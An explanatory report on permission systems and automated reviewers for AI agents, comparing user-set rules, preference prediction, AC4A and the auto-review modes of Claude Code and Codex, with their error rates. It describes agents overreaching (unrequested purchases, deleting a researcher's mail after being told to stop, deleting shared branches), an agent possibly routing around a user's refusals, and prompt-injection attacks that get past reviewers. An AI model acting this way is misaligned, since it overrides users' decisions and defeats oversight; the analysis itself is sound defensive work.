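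Weng borrows a solution from banking and from hardware wallets, the small devices that store the keys to digital currency. These show the amount and recipient on a display that malicious software on the computer can't change. The equivalent for an agent would work like this:

1. A separate program, which the agent can't control, intercepts each action before it happens.
2. The program works out from the action itself what it would do, and ignores the agent's description.
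3. The user sees the result, and answers, through a channel that the agent can neither draw on nor click.
4. The program stores a digital fingerprint of the approved action. If the agent then tries to run anything else under that approval, the fingerprints don't match and the program refuses.

Weng built a prototype of the second and fourth steps and assumed the other two. The prototype flagged 90% of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to abuse ordinary software tools. It identified a specific danger in only 405 of the flagged commands and flagged the other 792 because it couldn't determine what they did. It also marked 87% of 28,798 normal commands as impossible to inspect. Users would see a warning for nearly every command, which would bring back approval fatigue. Trusting more tools would reduce the warnings, but every abusive command the prototype failed to flag used a tool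 it already trusted.

Ruth's assistant may be an easier case. A shell command can hide almost anything, but an email has a recipient and a text, and a ride has a destination and a price. Software could copy these details straight from the tool call into the approval prompt, so Ruth would see the attacker's address instead of the assistant's summary. She would still have to notice that the address was wrong. Weng promises only that the display is accurate and tested no human participants.

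An accurate approval can also go out of date, which *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls "stale consent". Ruth might approve a message to a mailing list, and somebody might add a new member before the assistant sends it. The tool call hasn't changed, but the message now also goes to a stranger. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes approvals that work once and expire if the relevant circumstances change. If a company approves the payment of an invoice and then blocks the supplier, the old approval no longer authorises the payment. Such approvals follow Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered permissions, but they also require asking the user more often.

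The scope of a refusal can be just as unclear. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and kept working. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. If Ruth refuses to let her assistant send her flight details to the travel desk, she presumably also doesn't want it to put them in a shared calendar that the travel desk can read. A "Deny" button that blocks only that message doesn't carry out her decision.

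## Can people set permission rules in advance?

If Ruth set a standing rule against sending travel details to strangers, she wouldn't have to recognise the "travel desk" as an attacker, or refuse again when the assistant tried another route. She would also see fewer permission prompts, which might slow approval fatigue. But she would have to choose the rule without knowing which actions it would later affect, and software would have to work out which tool calls it covers.

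### One day, three ways to supervise

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested standing rules on US residents recruited through a paid testing service, excluding anyone who worked in the software industry. Yan analysed the decisions of 113 people, each of whom supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day that involved an inbox, a calendar and a trip to the airport.

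The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning extras the assistant added on its own initiative, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. The scenario had no attacker, and participants risked none of their own money or data.

Thirty-four people had to allow or refuse every action. For another 44, a model (Claude Sonnet 5) allowed the actions it classified as fitting the request, and they decided only about the rest. The remaining 35 set their own rules before the day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), they chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". No option was preselected.

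Yan calls these consequence categories because they describe what an action does rather than which tool performs it, so a rule about spending covers rides, insurance and lounge passes. Five of the 18 actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Model cleared routine actions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
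| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimated that they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who reviewed each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), or about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person in one day. The assistant still completed nearly all the necessary work in every group.

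The rules reduced the number of prompts, but they may not have saved time. The estimated saving was 13 seconds, with an interval from 46 seconds saved to 21 seconds lost. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since people set the rules only once.

### Most people chose "ask"

The 35 people made 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen people chose "ask" in all four categories.

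An "ask" rule only defers the decision to a permission prompt. This group faced 245 overreach actions, seven per person. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and their "ask" rules produced prompts for the other 199. The group approved 133 of these prompts (67%). The table shows the share of prompts that people approved for each action.

| Overreach action | Approved every action | Model cleared routine actions | Set their own rules |
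|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

Part of the difference arises because ten of the 35 rule-setters had chosen "never" for private information, so only the less cautious people were prompted about private messages. But a gap remains when all 35 are counted, whatever rule they had set. The assistant read private messages in 19 of those cases (54%), compared with 35% in the group asked to approve every action. For all seven actions together, the figures were 60% and 40%.

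Yan's data can't show why the rule-setters approved more. Perhaps they felt they had already dealt with the important decisions, or took each prompt as a sign that the assistant was respecting their wishes.

Choosing "ask" was understandable because the categories were so broad. Someone who chose "never" for every category would have blocked all seven overreach actions, but also six of the eleven necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. Before the day began, Yan had asked everyone about two examples in each category. When a rule-setter gave different answers to the two examples, their rule for that category was usually "ask" (53 of 66 cases).

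People were also reluctant to commit to a rule when their preferences seemed clear. In 22 cases, a rule-setter answered "never" to both examples in a category or "automatically" to both, but the rule-setter went on to choose the matching rule in only 11 of them.

### Were the approvals mistakes?

Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it, even if the user was happy with it. Many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight, and every rule-setter who saw that prompt approved it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Although the paper concerns practitioners, the distinction applies here too, since someone who accepts a $12 insurance policy may simply want insurance.

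Even so, helpful extras probably don't explain the result. Without the airport call, the rule-setters approved 61% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 32% for people who approved every action. The rule-setters also approved 24 of the 56 prompts they saw for kinds of actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have paid less attention.

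Recruitment is a weakness of the study. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but only 16 of the first 94 usable participants were in the group that set rules. Random assignment with equal odds would almost never leave a group that small, so either the odds were unequal or more people dropped out of that group. Yan then recruited extra people for that group alone. Among the first 94 participants, though, the rule-setters still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, so the result doesn't depend on the extra recruits.

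The rule-setters blocked about 14.5 points less than the model-assisted group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The model's 54% is also a poor measure of how well an automated reviewer could protect people, because this reviewer could not block anything. It referred all seven overreach actions to the user, along with three necessary ones, and people then approved nearly half of the overreach. If it had blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all seven, but it would also have blocked the three necessary actions and left the user without a ride to the airport.

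All three groups said they felt in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. A vendor could therefore add a rules screen that customers like but that doesn't make them safer.

Yan suggests showing people what an "ask" rule will mean before they choose it, for example by previewing the prompts it would produce. The assistant could also propose narrower rules. If Ruth had approved several messages to the same friend, it might offer to allow messages to that friend and keep asking about new recipients. For actions she could undo, a short countdown could give her time to cancel without requiring an answer. Yan hasn't tested these ideas.

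### From a wish to a blocked tool call

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let permissions vary from user to user. They classified each system by how it handles three steps.

1. *Specification*: the user expresses what the agent may do.
2. *Derivation*: the system turns this into a rule in its own internal form.
3. *Enforcement*: while the agent works, the system checks its actions against the rule.

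The proposals differ most visibly in how much they require of the user. The counts in this table total 22 because one proposal offers two methods.

| Method of specification | What Ruth would do | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| None | Make her request and let the system infer what it permits | 5 |
| Ordinary language | Write "only email people I know" | 6 |
| Fixed choices | Pick "always", "once" or "never" | 5 |
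| Security labels | Mark information as private or public | 3 |
| Structured rules | State tools and conditions in a special policy language | 2 |
| Code | Write a program | 1 |

Yan's four rules were fixed choices. Nine of the 21 proposals can use the user's choice exactly as she made it, so deriving the rule adds no errors. Others use a model to translate her words into a rule or to predict the rule she would want.

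Twelve of the proposals can enforce permission rules with ordinary code. Most of the others involve a model in enforcement, and one relies on the agent to comply. Yan describes a case that shows the danger of relying on the agent. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but nothing outside the model enforced her instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

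### Matching tools to categories

Ordinary code can enforce a rule like "never delete anything" only if it can identify which tools delete things, and an agent's tools may come from many developers. Yan built a prototype to match such rules to tools.

1. When the agent connects to a service, the service supplies a list of its tools, with each tool's name, description and the details it needs.
2. A program between the agent and the service passes this information to a language model. The model labels each tool by what it does (for example read, send, spend or delete), how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anyone or anything beyond the user's own files and accounts.
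3. The program stores the labels. When the agent later calls the tool, the program looks up the user's rules for those labels. If several rules apply, the strictest wins.
4. The program then runs the call, blocks it or shows a permission prompt. It also shows a prompt if no rule applies or the model was unsure of its labels.

To measure the model's accuracy, three people labelled 120 tools by hand, including many that Yan chose because they were ambiguous or risky. Yan used 20 of these to refine the instructions and tested the model on the other 100. On those 100, the model identified the tool's main action correctly 90% of the time, but matched the complete set of action labels only 69% of the time. On all 120 tools, it got the complete set right 72.5% of the time, compared with 43% for a simpler method that searched for words such as "delete".

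Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Asking the user about uncertain cases cut the misses from 14% to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. It helped only a little because the model was confident about most of its mistakes, and its uncertainty triggered a prompt for only three of the 120 tools.

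The model was also inconsistent. Yan had it label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of the tools received different action labels on different runs. A rule could therefore protect Ruth one day and fail after the software relabelled the tool. The test tools were harder than average, so the usual error rate may be lower. But they all had honest descriptions, and a malicious developer could describe a tool that deletes files as one that tidies them.

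Even correct labels can't distinguish a message to Ruth's friend from one to the attacker, because they describe the tool and not the particular call. Yan had assigned every action to its category by hand, so the 113 participants faced none of these errors, and the weak protection in the experiment came only from their choices.

### Predicting what the user would choose

If people don't want to write rules, software could try to learn their preferences from past decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 203 of the 205 US adults recruited online. (This is a different team from the one that surveyed 203 developers.) Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, they decided whether the assistant could share certain information with a tool, such as a passport number with a travel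 service. They could answer yes or no, either permanently or just that once.

When the task needed the information, participants in Wu and colleagues' study chose a permanent answer about 45% of the time. Only 19% of the rules in Yan's experiment were as decisive. People may find it easier to commit to an answer about one tool and one piece of data than to a rule about all private information. But the studies also differed in other ways. For example, Wu and colleagues told participants that they were training the assistant.

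The researchers combined two methods of predicting a person's decisions. In the first, a language model predicted the next decision from the person's earlier ones and from details such as age and attitude to privacy. The second was collaborative filtering, which streaming services use to recommend films. It finds people who have made similar choices and assumes that they will continue to agree. The combined system adds the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering to the language model's input.

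The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. It would have shared 15.2% of the information that users wanted to withhold, and withheld 14.8% of what they wanted to share. Always sharing would have been right 69% of the time, because users mostly chose to share.

The system was more accurate when it had a person's past decisions to learn from. Without any, it was right 66.9% of the time, slightly less often than the program that always shares, but it withheld most of what users wanted to protect, which that program never does. Decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%. A new user like Ruth would get the least reliable predictions at first, when she is also least familiar with the tool.

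The system could leave doubtful cases to the user. When Wu and colleagues accepted only the system's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but those predictions covered only 25.9% of requests. Ruth would still have to answer the other three quarters, and about one in eighteen automatic decisions would be wrong.

The system's accuracy also varied across users and types of data. It predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but averaged 69.7% for the fifth of users with the lowest accuracy. One person willingly shared data about travel and health but not about shopping, finance or social life, and the system got only 49% of that person's decisions right. It predicted all choices about hobbies correctly, but only 59.1% of choices about payment details. Most of its mistakes with payment details were refusals to share them, which are safer than leaks but would stop Ruth's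 assistant from paying for the car.

These results come from easier cases than a real assistant would handle. Wu and colleagues tested the system only on permanent answers and left out people who had given few of them. This excluded decisions that people wanted to make case by case, and most of the rules in Yan's experiment called for such decisions.

A more basic difficulty is that people don't always choose well. In some scenarios, the assistant asked for information the task didn't need. Participants shared it 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they recognised that it wasn't. The researchers had warned them that the assistant might ask for too much. A system that predicted these choices perfectly would share the same unnecessary data, and the user would no longer see a prompt that let her object.

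### Turning a sentence into a rule

Another approach lets users describe what they want in their own words, then gives them a precise rule to check. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a prototype that attaches permissions to the things an agent might use, such as a month of a calendar or a particular flight. If Ruth wants her assistant to look at her schedule for July, she could say so and then check a rule that applies to that month of her calendar.

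1. The calendar's developer has already arranged its contents as a tree, in which each year contains months and each month contains days.
2. Ruth types a request to let the assistant see her July schedule. A language model turns it into a formal permission to read July 2026.
3. She reviews this permission, changes it if necessary, and approves it.
4. Whenever the assistant tries to use the calendar, code from the calendar's developer works out which permissions that call needs.
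5. AC4A subtracts what Ruth has granted from what the call needs. It allows the call only if nothing is left over.

If the assistant asks for all events from July 20 to August 5, AC4A blocks the call because Ruth's permission covers the July dates but not August 1 to 5. It would also block an attempt to add an event on July 10, since she granted permission only to read. A language model helps write the rule, but ordinary code enforces it, so an attacker's email can't override the check.

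Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a calendar, a travel service and a digital wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read July or create an event in June. It could search for flights but not book one until the user granted permission for that flight, and it then needed further permission to read the credit card. For agents that use a browser, AC4A covered the forbidden parts of a web page before the agent saw it.

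This precision makes more work for the user. The flight example required several grants, and the prototype can't yet express a simple condition such as "spend no more than $200". Permissions also last until the user removes them. Someone who lets the agent change one appointment also lets it delete any other appointment on that day, and the permission still applies weeks later.

Somebody also has to write and maintain the descriptions of each service, which Sharma and Grossman consider the main practical obstacle. They made a working version for Microsoft's Outlook calendar without Microsoft's help, but a redesign of the website could break it. On web pages, the agent can see anything that the description leaves out, whereas a fail-safe default would hide it.

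Sharma and Grossman didn't test the prototype on users, so nobody knows how often people would notice a mistake in a permission the model wrote for them. Users can also switch on a mode called YOLO, in which a language model grants any missing permissions without asking the user. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge that this mode isn't secure. A prompt injection could manipulate the model that writes the permissions, and the code that enforces them would then reliably apply a rule that suited the attacker.

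*PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes that a user's request should itself authorise only the specific operations it implies, so that she doesn't have to grant permissions separately. Asking an agent to send Bob $100 would permit that payment and no other transfer. This would suit someone who never opens the settings, if her request is specific enough. Ruth's request to "answer an invitation" doesn't name the recipient, so the system would have to get the name from her inbox, which also contains the attacker's email.

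### Low effort, precise rules and dependable checks

Michael and Roesner found that the 21 proposals mostly had three aims. Twelve were designed to reduce users' work. Eleven expressed their rules formally, in a precise notation that software can check for consistency. Twelve enforced their rules deterministically, meaning the same action under the same rule always gets the same answer. Michael and Roesner concluded that no proposal fully achieved all three aims, although they thought it was technically possible.

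That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because their own lists include a system called FORGE under all three aims. FORGE accepts policies in ordinary language, expresses them in a formal notation and enforces them with code. They named AC4A as one of the two systems that came closest, because it lacks only a fully formal definition of its rules.

The aims are hard to combine because a formal rule needs details that people leave out. For example, "Only email people I know" doesn't specify whether the airline, or a parent who wrote to Ruth once, counts as someone she knows. If she has to fill in such details, the system is no longer easy to use. If a model fills them in, it may get them wrong, and deterministic enforcement will then apply the wrong rule every time. None of the 21 proposals included a formal proof that its enforcement code was correct, so even a well-written rule might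 not always work as intended.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for comparing such designs under the same conditions. It tests six, each in three scenarios and with three kinds of simulated user. Users' decisions could make the agent considerably safer, and AI help could reduce the effort of making them. But no design did best in every situation, and from these results the researchers warn that designers must allow for users who grow tired of prompts.

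One of the six designs turned a single decision into a broader rule, which didn't always suit later cases. An example from Brigham and colleagues suggests why. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. If she approves the request, a rule to share family plans with anyone who asks would be too broad, but a rule for that sender alone wouldn't cover other relatives.

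Simulated users let researchers compare many designs with little effort, but they behave only as their creators expect. A simulation would have predicted Yan's result only if its creators had thought to include people who choose "ask" and then approve most requests.

Since people can't foresee every case, they need to be able to correct a rule later. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke permissions, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Two other proposals learned new rules from users' answers but gave them no way to prevent or reverse this.

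## Can a second model approve actions for the user?

An automated reviewer can assess each action when the agent proposes it, whereas a standing rule has to fit actions that nobody foresaw. Ruth also wouldn't have to configure the reviewer. Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used example. Anthropic built it for software developers and brought the same design to people like Ruth in autumn 2026.

### The order of decisions

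Many actions never reach the reviewer. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code goes through these steps and stops at the first one that applies, with a few exceptions for sensitive files and commands:

1. It follows any standing rule the user has set for the action. Auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules, such as one that permits every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the review.
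2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project folder. Developers usually keep a history of those files, so they can inspect an edit later and reverse it.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands and requests to outside services.

The reviewer then works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. Actions that pass the filter run. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again, reasons step by step, and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so the slow check adds little overhead.

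Anthropic gives the reviewer more than twenty default rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security settings or sending information to a service the user never mentioned. The reviewer also has to decide what the user authorised, and it must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent picked out branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

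### What the reviewer doesn't read

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes nearly everything else, including the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

It removes the agent's prose because that text could mislead the reviewer, for instance with a false claim that the user had already agreed. It removes the tool results because an attacker's text enters through them. In Ruth's case, the reviewer would never receive the fake travel notice. It would receive her request and a tool call that sends her booking to an address she never mentioned, and it could block the call without seeing the notice that prompted it.

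Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. When it also received the prose and the tool results, it did worse on cases of overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where the agent found a detail. Ruth asked her assistant to answer an invitation, but her friend's address appears only in the invitation. The reviewer would see two messages to addresses Ruth never typed, one to her friend and one to the attacker. It would have to tell them apart by their content and how well each fits her request.

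The agent still reads the attacker's text, so a separate scanner checks tool results first and adds a warning for the agent if a passage looks like a planted instruction. An attack therefore has to get past the scanner, mislead the agent, and produce an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that never saw the attack.

### After a block

The task continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

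The user can also influence the reviewer by typing in the conversation. If Ruth writes "don't send anything until I've read it", the reviewer should block all sending until she lifts the restriction. This is better than relying on the agent to comply, which failed for the safety researcher whose agent deleted her mail. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for each decision, and the software shortens long conversations to save space. If it drops Ruth's sentence, the restriction is lost. Anthropic recommends a standing rule for a firm guarantee.

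### The error rates of March 2026

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it published results from three tests. The first used real tool calls by its employees, the second used real cases of overreach, and the third used artificial attempts to send data out.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases of overreach) | 6.6% | 17% |
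| Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 artificial data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. Anthropic's 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also exclude overreach that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

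In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

The two kinds of error look different once dangerous actions are rare. Assume, purely for illustration, that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous.

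- The reviewer misses 17% of the 10 dangerous actions, so about 2 slip through and about 8 don't.
- It blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 40.
- Of the 48 or so blocks, only 8 are correct, or one in six.

If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, a reviewer with the same accuracy would be correct in about two thirds of its blocks but would approve 17 dangerous actions.

A wrong block usually does little harm, since the agent tries another way. But the calculation shows why blocks don't prove that the system works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". If dangerous actions are as rare as in the example, most of those blocks were false alarms. People who are asked about blocked actions might also learn that the reviewer is usually wrong, and start approving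 the actions by habit.

### Later tests and a new default

Anthropic then had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the reviewer over two weeks by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

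That figure includes the attacks Anthropic had seen. The set Apollo kept back is a better test. On that set, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. If its miss rate on this set also started at 12%, it fell to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks. But Anthropic gave no new false-positive rate, and a reviewer can always catch more attacks by blocking more actions of every kind.

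Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 2.4% of those with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages don't show how common harm was across all sessions. For example, if the systems had flagged 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions but only 100 of 10,000 manual ones, there would be about seven harmful auto-mode sessions and six harmful manual ones, so auto mode would have no advantage.

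Anthropic also relied on its experiment with 1,053 testers, who refused far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewer did. The company changed the default in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode becomes available as a preview on the Team plan |
| July 10 | It becomes available to all Claude Code users |
| August 14 | It becomes the default in Claude Code on individual and Team plans |
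| Late October | It starts to become the default in most Claude apps on those plans |

Until then, the default was manual approval, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described as "purposefully conservative". Since August, the new default has extended to users on every plan who run Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

The October change matters most for non-expert users but has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic says its published results apply specifically to Claude Code. They don't show how often the reviewer misjudges an email, a calendar entry or a form on a website. Some of the design's assumptions also fit Ruth's tasks less well. For example, she can't take back an email the way a developer can reverse an edit to a project file.

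Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes how the company adapted the design for browsing. "Automatically approve" is the default in the Claude Cowork version of the browser assistant. Whatever mode the user chooses, Claude must get explicit permission before entering sensitive information or granting an app access to an account. Anthropic also forbids it to make purchases, permanently delete emails or carry out instructions it finds in emails and web pages. Ruth therefore couldn't use it to pay for her ride, which is inconvenient but removes one way to lose money.

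The guide advises people to watch what Claude does, or consider approving each step themselves, when the work involves money, important files or "messages sent as you". Ruth's reply to her friend is such a message, but she has never opened the settings and is unlikely to read the guide, so she would send it in the automatic mode.

### How Codex divides the work

OpenAI released a similar feature, auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. The reviewer checks only requests to go beyond Codex's sandbox, such as using the internet or changing a file elsewhere on the computer. In Claude Code, the sandbox and the reviewer are separate features that users can combine.

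*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. Manual approval would have prompted the user 720 times.

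The Codex reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it normally reads the tool results and the messages the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look things up itself. A reviewer like this could see that an address came from the friend's invitation, but it would also read the attacker's email, which Claude Code's reviewer never does.

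In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and missed 9.7%. Anthropic's missed 17%, but those were real cases, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's is better. OpenAI's reviewer also refused 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deleting and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

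The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This is a weak test of false alarms because developers approve nearly everything, including dangerous commands, so the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the remaining 0.9%.

OpenAI's default is more cautious than Anthropic's. According to TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, ChatGPT's desktop app starts in a mode that asks users for permission, and users can turn on auto-review in the settings.

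### When the request is ambiguous

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most critical independent test of auto mode, used requests that left room for misunderstanding. Its test set, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete stored files or branches. Some named a single target, while others were as vague as a remark that some old jobs "could use attention". An answer key listed what the agent was allowed to change in each case.

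Claude Code attempted 253 changes, 142 of which exceeded what the answer key permitted. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes. With auto mode, the agent safely completed 32.8% of tasks, only slightly more than the 29.7% it safely completed without a reviewer.

One cause was the exemption for project files. The agent made 93 of its changes by editing files in the project folder, which in this test recorded the state of jobs and stored data. Nobody reviewed those edits, and 51 of them were unauthorised. But the exemption explains only part of the result. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the unauthorised changes among the 160 it did check, and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

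The reviewer was more cautious with requests about live systems than with requests about test systems, but not much more accurate. Its false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the 81% directly with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured accidents in its employees' ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. The AmPermBench result also depends heavily on one kind of task, since deleting stored files accounts for 78 of the 115 misses. Both figures can be right for their own conditions, and Ruth's requests would probably fall somewhere in between. "Answer an invitation" is clear if she has only one, but "delete the old emails about the school trip" could cover hundreds of similar messages, some of which she needs.

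A follow-up study raised doubts about whether the reviewer could have known which actions were authorised. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. The reviewers allowed between 54% and 93% of the unauthorised actions. They blocked unauthorised actions about as often as authorised ones, and the small differences could have been due to chance.

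Yang and colleagues found that, of 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. This contradicts Ji and colleagues' description of their answer key as following mechanically from the wording of each request. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of projects, but the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, a limit that was not in the request.

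Yang and colleagues then added the missing limits to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Unauthorised actions allowed: original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked: original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

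The table doesn't rank the products, because each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent. But with the clearer requests, every reviewer made fewer errors of both kinds, which more caution alone couldn't achieve. Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company didn't produce this improvement. The clearer requests helped the agents even more. When the agents repeated all the tasks from the beginning, none proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs.

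The study is also relevant to Anthropic's decision to hide tool results from the reviewer. Showing the results to a range of models didn't reduce their overall miss rate when the requests were vague. When the limits were clear, it cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%, because the models could check who owned the job or file. Hiding the results therefore reduces accuracy somewhat. It remains unclear whether the protection against planted text justifies that loss, since the study included no attacks on the reviewer.

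These results suggest that the reviewer is more capable than it seemed, but that the user is in a worse position. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so every statement of them was complete and correct. Ruth would have to think of the limits herself, and the people in Yan's experiment found it hard to decide such things in advance. The assistant could ask her what she meant, as Yang and colleagues suggest, but Anthropic says auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

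### Can protection be a matter of probability?

Willison (2026) objects to the whole approach. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, he wrote in March that he was still unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that limits file access and network connections in the same way every time.

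The follow-up study illustrates his point. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer the same 24 unauthorised actions three times. It allowed 13 the first time, 10 the second and 16 the third.

The companies don't dispute this. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like auto-review to provide deterministic guarantees. *Permission modes*, the data company Snowflake's guide to a similar feature, says auto mode "isn't a security boundary". Anthropic says its own version doesn't guarantee safety. The companies disagree with Willison about how much a probabilistic safeguard is worth.

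A second model can be very useful against accidents, because an agent that overreaches isn't trying to get past the reviewer. Blocking 83% of its dangerous actions therefore prevents most of the harm. An attacker, however, can keep trying. If a hijacked agent has a 7% chance of getting any one harmful action approved, the miss rate from the Apollo tests, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.93ⁿ. That is about 20% after three attempts and 97% after fifty, which is why the limit of three blocks in a row matters. But the limit applies to one session, and an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people.

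An attacker can also design an attack for a particular product. Rehberger did this within weeks of the Trajectory Labs evaluation, in which every attack on Claude in auto mode had failed. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that his attack succeeded in three or four runs out of five, depending on the variant. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that attacks can still succeed after every attack in a fixed test has failed.

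Anthropic's main reply is that the reviewer should be compared with what people do now. Many developers skip permission prompts, and others approve them without reading. For them, a reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement. Anthropic concedes that it may be worse for someone who checks every action carefully. Willison accepts much of this, but in August he still wanted to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

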